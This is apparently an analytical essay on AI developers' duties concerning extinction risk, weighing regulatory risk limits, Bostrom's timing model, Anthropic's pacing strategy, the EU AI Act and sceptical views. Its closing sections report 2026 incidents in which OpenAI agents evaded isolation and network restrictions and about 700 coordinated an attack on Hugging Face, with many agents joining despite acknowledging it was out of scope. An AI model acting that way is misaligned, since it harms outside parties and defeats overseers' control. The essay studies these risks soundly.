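Regulators have to decide what risks are tolerable without asking everyone. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out rough limits on a person's yearly chance of death. HSE regards 1 in 10,000 as the most that an activity may impose on a member of the public "in the wider interest of society", and 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

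If AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction within ten years, and the risk is spread evenly over those years, every living person has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it each year.

| | Yearly chance of death | Chance over ten years | Expected deaths if 8 billion people bear it for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable to HSE | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
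| HSE's limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| The 1% example | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

The risk in the example is ten times the limit for the public and equal to the limit for workers, who at least receive wages and can resign. HSE would rule out an activity whose risk was above the limit, whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, said that operators must reduce such a risk "almost irrespective of cost".

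The comparison shows that a 1% risk, though it sounds small, is far higher than regulators let a chemical plant impose on people living nearby. But it assumes that the 1% is a meaningful estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of past failures, but there is no such record for human extinction. If the true figure were 0.05%, the yearly risk would be 1 in 20,000, which is within HSE's limit. A guess about extinction could easily be wrong by that factor of 20, in either direction. Whether such probabilities are credible at all is a separate dispute.

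HSE describes the limits as guidelines and says that they "rarely bite", because public concern usually settles the matter first. It also designed them for risks to individuals, so they do not account for everyone dying together. Under a separate HSE criterion for major industrial sites, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The extinction in the example is five times as frequent as that. The inspectors' guide extended this criterion to other death tolls by lowering the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, that would give about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never intended such a use, and no one could demonstrate that any technology was that safe. But the tolerable frequency should fall as the death toll rises, so the limit for individuals probably understates the objection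 to a 1% risk.

### Why the duty falls on developers

People other than developers could also prevent a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts who is responsible for 24 kinds of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. It divided responsibility into obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts to address a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm).

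The experts assigned primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. MIT notes that aviation and nuclear power have the same pattern, but that mandatory standards and liability rules in those industries press the responsible parties to act.

Expert opinion on who has an obligation doesn't explain why they have it. The reasons have to come from capability and causal influence. A developer decides whether to train a model and how to design it. A user can't inspect or retrain the model, and a member of the public who has never used it can do even less. The study also covers more than the strict view does, since its 24 risks include discrimination and unemployment. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic"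 outcome within five years, but an outcome could qualify by causing $100 billion in damage without any deaths.

The case for holding governments responsible is also strong, and one expert rated their responsibility above that of companies. A state can stop every developer on its territory. But its duty is to prevent harm by others, which takes laws, inspectors and often the help of other states. On the strict view, a developer's duty is to refrain from imposing the risk, which it can do without anyone's help. It therefore can't excuse itself by saying that a government failed to stop it.

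The law could enforce part of this duty through liability. The legal scholar Sacha Molitorisz proposed in *The right to not be extinct* (UTS, 2023) replacing "buyer beware" with "seller beware", so that digital companies are liable for the harm their services cause. This would work better for defamation or copied artwork than for extinction, because after extinction nobody would be left to sue or pay damages.

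### The lives that delay would cost

The most serious challenge to the strict view is that refusing the risk also leads to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure most of what kills them.

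His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be about 33%.

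People could also launch later, when it is safer, so these thresholds are not recommendations. In the model, about one person in 40 dies each year without superintelligence, so waiting is worthwhile only if safety work lowers the risk fast enough to outweigh those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a table of the best delays. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero for an initial risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and more than nine years for 50%. If people also discount future years of life by 3% annually, the last two delays grow to 2.6 and 11.3 years. Bostrom's rough advice is to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause before full deployment. He adds that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

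By the same arithmetic, the 80 million expected deaths in the 1% example equal about 470 days of deaths at the current rate. If superintelligence could prevent all the deaths that now occur, starting the day it arrived, a 470-day delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point to save lives overall. That assumption is demanding, because treatments designed by a superintelligence might still need clinical trials. Bostrom expects medical advances from systems just short of superintelligence to take time, both because of trials and because the treatments would have to be supplied to the whole world.

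A defender of the strict view can accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still object that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, however good the odds. An AI launch would put all eight billion people at risk together, and Bostrom acknowledges that their interests differ. Other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A healthy 20-year-old who would rather wait could not opt out of the risk.

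But an 80-year-old who wants the operation can't have it if the 20-year-old refuses, and defenders of the strict view have to explain why the refusal should prevail. They usually argue that killing is worse than failing to save. A developer whose model kills the 20-year-old has caused her death, whereas a developer that builds nothing leaves the 80-year-old to die of causes it did not create. Someone who sees no moral difference between killing and failing to save will find little reason to hold the strict view. The distinction also gives less support to a government ban, because a government that forbids the work actively blocks a possible cure.

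Even if some risk of extinction is worth taking, developers may be the wrong people to decide how much. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, but noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Executives also stand to gain money and fame that the other people exposed to the risk won't share.

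Bostrom's calculation also counts only people alive now. He deliberately left the interests of future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper, he had found that counting those generations can in theory make even very long delays worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

Delay would also do less harm if the medical benefits came from another source. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then expose people to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does at current death rates. A developer that wants to save the people who die every day could work on AI systems built only for medicine, which might slow ageing this much with far less risk of extinction.

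## The view that developers may build if they reduce the risk

A company that refuses to train frontier models does not stop its rivals from training them. On the conditional view, a developer may therefore build such models, even at some risk of extinction, if it reduces the risk as far as it can. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a prominent defender of this view. He claims that Anthropic's presence makes AI safer for everyone, which goes further than the familiar excuse that somebody else would build AI anyway.

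### The laboratories' case

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He gives a fuller defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later. There he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. Since many organisations can build powerful AI, he thinks the total risk can be lower with a careful company than without it.

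A developer could reduce the risk partly by publishing safety techniques that others then adopt, and partly by setting norms, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own strategy, but there is also a public example. After Anthropic committed in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

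The laboratories also argue that safety research needs frontier models. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive people to any great extent. He compares using them to study alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intends) to using bacteria to study human psychology. OpenAI's plans depend even more on advanced models. Its first goal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment.

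This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. If that is true, researchers could study them for years without training a more powerful one. A developer that wants to train the next model for the sake of safety should be able to say what researchers could learn from it that they can't learn from current ones.

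Amodei admits to a tension in his strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks the better practices don't make up for the race, because he considers even Anthropic's "woefully inadequate".

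### A sum with a 10% risk

Suppose that the companies already building AI create a 10% chance of human extinction, and that a new company is deciding whether to join them. Its safety work would remove some of the risk. Its competition would add some, because it would hurry the others and because one more developer could make a fatal mistake. The table shows the total risk after it joins, for some invented figures:

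| | Competition adds 0.5 points | Competition adds 1 point | Competition adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work removes 0.5 points | 10% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Safety work removes 1 point | 9.5% | 10% | 12% |
| Safety work removes 3 points | 7.5% | 8% | 10% |

Joining is justified when a company removes more risk than it adds. A company that removes 1 point and adds half a point lowers the risk from 10% to 9.5%, which among eight billion people means 40 million fewer expected deaths. If it adds 3 points instead, expected deaths rise by 160 million despite the same safety work. Even in the best case in the table, a 7.5% risk remains, so someone who holds the strict view would still object to the company taking part.

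The table leaves out a third option, which is to reduce the risk from outside the industry. A company that removes 3 percentage points of risk and adds 1 would lower the risk from 10% to 8%. If its founders instead studied existing models or campaigned for regulation, and removed 2.5 points that way, the risk would fall to 7.5%. A developer has to show that joining the industry is better than the best other use of the same people and money, which is harder than showing that it is better than doing nothing.

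Nobody can put real figures in this table today. To measure how much risk Anthropic's safety work has removed, someone would have to compare the actual world with one in which Anthropic was never founded. Release dates and investments are easier to observe, but nobody can tell from them whether a rival hurried because of Anthropic or would have hurried anyway. OpenAI's promise to copy the evaluators is evidence that Anthropic has some good influence, but not that this influence outweighs the acceleration. The people who know most about both effects work for the company and have a financial stake in the answer.

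Amodei says that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Even if all these sacrifices were genuine, they show that the company is willing to make them, not that total risk went down.

### "Someone else will build it"

Every competitor can make the same argument. Sam Altman made it in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit. He wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two founded OpenAI with others later that year. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each new company could see itself as the responsible alternative, but it also gave the next founders another competitor to worry about.

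The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them, and a keener chemist will take it if he refuses. Williams objected to moral theories on which George should obviously accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Someone who judges actions only by their results might still tell George to take the job, since filling the only vacancy would keep the keener chemist out. But starting a new AI company doesn't remove a careless one.

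One company may be more careful than the others, so the argument can be right for that company even though every company can make it. But the benefit shrinks as more companies act on it. Suppose again that the risk starts at 10% and each entrant adds 1 percentage point. The first also removes 2 points through safety work, and each later entrant removes half as much as the one before, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. The first entrant lowers the risk to 9%, the second leaves it there, and by the fifth it has risen to about 11.1%. The third, fourth and fifth should have stayed out, though each could sincerely believe that it would lower the risk as the first did.

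A company's claim to be unusually careful is weak evidence that it is. Outsiders need evidence that would be hard to fake, such as long delays or access for critics. The claim that others will build AI anyway needs evidence too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. It also argues that the company winning the race should not be the one to regulate it. Large developers also influence how likely others are to build AI, since they can lobby for or against limits and their releases show rivals what is possible.

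### What "minimise" requires in practice

A developer that claims to reduce the risk as far as it can should at least be doing the following:

- It sets capability thresholds before training, and decides which safeguards each one requires. Thresholds based on known dangers can miss new ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests adding limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he reports that strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once the logarithm of the company's measure fell below 0.8. He expects more abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.
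- It tests models before it releases them, and before its own staff rely on them. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising such tests.
- It protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. A thief who copies them can remove the safeguards, so a careful developer with poor security may end up arming a careless one.
- It writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use, and lets critics attack it. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s. Pachocki wants developers to agree on standards for testing theirs before a model's first use.
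- It is ready to stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, although the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause in February 2026. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find this out, or of why Amodei believes that safe building is possible. A useful commitment would name in advance the test results that would make the company stop.

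A developer could take all of these measures and still face a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the conditional view also needs a standard for how much effort is enough.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 1949, after a fatal collapse in a coal mine, an English court explained that an operator may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

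This would be very demanding if applied to extinction. HSE, the workplace regulator that set the limits on yearly risk, valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001. A precaution that cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, so it would be worth about £8 billion even before allowing for gross disproportion. Developers might easily have to delay for a few months. But nobody can yet show that a given precaution reduces the risk by that much, so a developer could always dispute the benefit.

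The conditional view is looser than the ALARP standard, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies ALARP only to risks below its upper limits, whereas the conditional view has no upper limit. If the risk without a company is 30% and the company can lower it to 25%, the conditional view allows the company to build.

The other difference is that an AI developer can argue that a costly precaution would let a less careful rival take the lead, and so raise the total risk. A chemical company can't justify omitting a safety valve by saying that a more careless company would otherwise take its customers. The developer's argument will sometimes be true, but it also gives every developer a reason to stop taking precautions once they put it at a disadvantage, and outsiders can rarely check whether a developer is sincere. To apply ALARP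 to AI, a regulator would probably have to ignore this argument when judging a single company, and instead impose the same rule on its rivals.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes the same rule on rivals, at least when they sell in Europe. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

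Article 55 requires the developers of these models to:

1. evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks;
3. document serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
4. keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

These are roughly the measures that the conditional view recommends, but the Act does not state how far a developer must reduce the risk. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories examine four risks in particular: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance what level of risk would be acceptable, explain in a report to the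 EU's AI Office why a model meets it, and not proceed if it doesn't. Each developer proposes its own criteria, so it could choose lenient ones, although the AI Office can challenge them. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it must still comply with the Act.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, far more than the $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also restrict a model or make the developer withdraw it from the European market, which is closer to what a developer must do under the conditional view if its model is too dangerous.

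The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, so they could largely exclude a model that a developer keeps for its own research. The laboratories are most worried about models in this gap, and a model used to build its successors might be the most dangerous kind.

### What developers said and did in 2026

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay and linked to the letter's website. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind since 2023: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. A more capable swarm of agents, he warned, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

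1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because it would be legally difficult for competitors to do alone.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify compliance.

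By then, OpenAI had paused some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and it kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around network restrictions, the company said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes the September pause as a real competitive sacrifice. But OpenAI made these decisions after its agents had broken into other people's systems, whereas a duty to minimise risk applies before an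 incident.

Anthropic began to carry out its commitment in October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

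This is stronger evidence of care than a promise, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and they cannot examine the architecture of its models. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Mowshowitz thinks the access falls short of what the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

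On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it "lazy" to assume, as laboratories usually do, that superintelligence is inevitable and safety is the only remaining problem, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improved itself without limits, and said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path. In a later post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers. Meta might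 find this easier than its rivals would, because it has billions of users.

### How long one company can hold back

Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work. It also adopted an experimental rule that when a new model advances the frontier, staff will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

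So a company can restrain itself without waiting for the others, at least for some weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, two such delays would use up nearly all of it. Yet in September he said that safety research needed an extra year or two. On these numbers, no company could take that long and stay in front unless its rivals slowed down too.

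The waiting periods differ in the same way. Amodei suggests that a law binding all frontier developers should require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long. His proposed law would also let a government block unsafe models. Some safety experts consider even this too weak, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence.

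Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stopped releasing frontier models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month in which it announced the delay, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Continued releases are consistent with Amodei's definition of pacing, which excludes a halt, but they mean that the delay covers only one stage of one future model while other work continues. Musk, who supported Amodei's September essay, said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it but does little to prevent a loss of control inside the company.

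OpenAI says it has to make safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures partly to remedy this, although competitors can see from them how far the company has got. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to agree on standards while legislators work, since laws take time. Agreement between governments looked harder in September. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's Global Times treated the plan as an attempt to hold China back.

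Amodei still regards a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his case for building depends on others refusing to pause, and a verifiable agreement would remove that case. If he wouldn't, he is justifying the risk by AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, rather than by the threat from less careful rivals.

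## The view that the risk is too uncertain to create a special duty

Amodei and Häggström disagree about what a careful company should do, but both think AI could kill everyone. Sceptics think people know too little about that danger for it to give developers any special duty. Some expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary safeguards to work. Others think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. The philosopher David Thorstad objects more narrowly to the arithmetic that makes existential risk look more important than everything else.

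### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for ordinary safeguards in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, not trivial. They distinguish between AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. Methods can improve within months, but organisations take years to rearrange their work around a new tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to gain much from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

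On this account, slow adoption matters for safety because AI does harm mainly when people deploy it, and organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that a system that took orders so literally would fail long before anyone gave it power. If its owner sent it to get paperclips quickly, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and the owner would shut it down. A deceptive system could behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it.

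They would also put the main defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can stop a fraud whoever wrote it. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said that keeping control of AI without first aligning its aims doesn't seem "particularly hard".

They still accept quite a few duties, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, lists auditing among the measures that both camps support. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as requiring licences to build it or banning the publication of model weights. They want stronger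 justification for measures that restrict people before there is evidence of harm, burden people other than the wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking.

Their thesis is more convincing about jobs than about safety. The guide says the two arguments are largely separate, and the 2026 essay concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. An agent that escapes control wouldn't have to wait either. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces own most of the weapons that could kill on the largest scale. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, disputes six of their claims, including that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment.

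### The asteroid comparison

The claim that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative risk" is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor use this term for a risk that may be zero, where further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements of its path settled which. By contrast, an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war over the next decade at 10% is uncertain about decisions that nobody has made yet, and no measurement today would remove that uncertainty.

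The distinction is useful, but speculative risks can still create duties. When YR4's estimated chance of hitting Earth passed 1%, astronomers issued an international warning and then observed it with some of the world's best telescopes. They had a duty to investigate the risk even though it was quite possibly zero. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something similar for AI, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy.

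However, watching an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, whereas a developer may have to build a more powerful model to learn whether it is dangerous. The comparison therefore supports research on existing models much better than training a more powerful one to test it.

### Harms that are already happening

On 31 March 2023, a few days after the pause letter became public, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. They objected that the letter dwelt on an imagined future and neglected harms that companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power in a few hands, among other things. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that a few technology leaders and famous scientists dominate the debate, and that the AI safety field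 has ranked speculative risks above immediate ones that affect people unequally.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested in 2025 whether talk of extinction makes people less worried about present harms from AI, such as bias or disinformation. In survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion. It doesn't show how legislators divide their time or how foundations divide their money. Time and money are more limited than worry, so talk of extinction could still draw them away from present harms.

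The critics also say the warnings serve the companies' interests. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to invest in, and fear can help a large firm obtain rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This is a good reason to discount what an executive says about extinction, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. Companies also have a motive to play down danger when they want to release something, and many people with no stake in an AI company give the same warnings.

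A developer can't use this critique as an excuse to do less. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to document and disclose their training data, make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products produce. The line between present and future harms has also become less clear since 2023. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the breach was both a present harm and a small example of the loss of control that the pause letter's supporters feared.

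### Thorstad's arithmetic

Some philosophers argue that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else because the future could contain an enormous number of people. On this view, even a tiny reduction in risk would be worth more than saving everyone who now dies of malaria. In papers published from 2022 onwards, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that the risk is high, and shows that a high risk weakens their case.

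In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in each century. The expected number of centuries that humanity will survive is then (1 − r)/r. With r at 20%, this is 4. Eliminating this century's risk would raise the total to 5, because humanity would be certain to survive this century and could still expect 4 more after it. With r at 1%, it would raise the total from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. More generally, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, however high the risk is.

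The gain is so limited because people who survive this century still face the risks of the next one. Those who think the future is astronomically valuable can reply that the danger is temporary, and that humanity will be much safer after the next century or two. If so, surviving now would make a very long future possible. Thorstad answers that they need strong evidence that the danger is temporary, because their conclusion depends on it.

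He also warns that small increases in the chance of surviving for very long periods are harder to achieve than they sound. Nick Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be enormously valuable. Suppose this means raising the chance of surviving a billion years from zero to 1 in 100 million. For humanity to have even that chance, the average risk per century would have to be below about 2 in a million, which an action that makes only this century safer can't achieve.

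Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good work. Even if he is right, one century of life for billions of people would still be a huge benefit. His argument also does little to weaken accounts of the developers' duty that count only people alive today, because the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% risk don't depend on what happens in later centuries. Häggström treated appeals to future generations as unnecessary and Bostrom's 2026 paper left them out, so neither relies on the arithmetic that Thorstad disputes.

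### What AI researchers say when asked

The largest survey of AI researchers seems to support the sceptics. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes coding most of the answers by hand and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. For instance, another coder might have grouped the further 4.0% of answers about alignment and control with existential risk.

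Because the question asked for one worry, the 3.4% leaves out researchers who think AI could cause extinction but worry more about something else. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misuse, because misuse is certain. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, two years before the incidents of 2026. The result is fairly good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' first worry, but weak evidence about how likely extinction is. Two thirds of the respondents also agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts, so a researcher who is not very worried about extinction can still hold developers to a demanding standard.

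AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on the long-term effects of AI, asked directly for probabilities. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers put three versions of a question about extinction, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", to different groups chosen at random:

| Cause of the catastrophe in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
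| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Catastrophes caused by losing control of AI are a subset of those caused by advances in AI, so they can't be more likely. Yet the median doubled from 5% to 10% when the question mentioned control, presumably because the wording gave respondents a specific story to imagine. AI Impacts had found the same medians a year earlier, with 738 respondents. The agreement shows that both researchers' opinions and the effect of the wording were stable.

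These figures are opinions because, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain, a well-grounded probability needs either records of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Nobody has either for an AI takeover, and individual estimates differ by factors of ten or more. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for a forecast hides their uncertainty and treats them as experts on the future, when their expertise is in building AI.

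All of this is a good reason not to treat 5% as a fact, but it doesn't justify assuming the risk is zero. A developer that dismisses every estimate as guesswork is still uncertain about the danger, and by carrying on as before it acts as if the lowest estimates were right.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models with reduced safeguards. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate. About 700 then worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the scale of this cooperation was one of the things that surprised her.

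OpenAI at first said that its models were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). METR's outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded that the models mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. According to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, many agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack was outside the scope of the test but joined in anyway. The article also mentions similar incidents with models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

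The findings about motive are provisional. The three investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

People who already disagreed about AI interpreted the attack differently. Cotra wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Some critics called the story a publicity stunt. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out that OpenAI had told the model to pursue complex attacks, and cites security experts who thought the model might not have escaped without a flaw in the test environment. An article from the University of Sydney describes the models as simply optimising, and warns against assuming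 they have minds because they talk like people.

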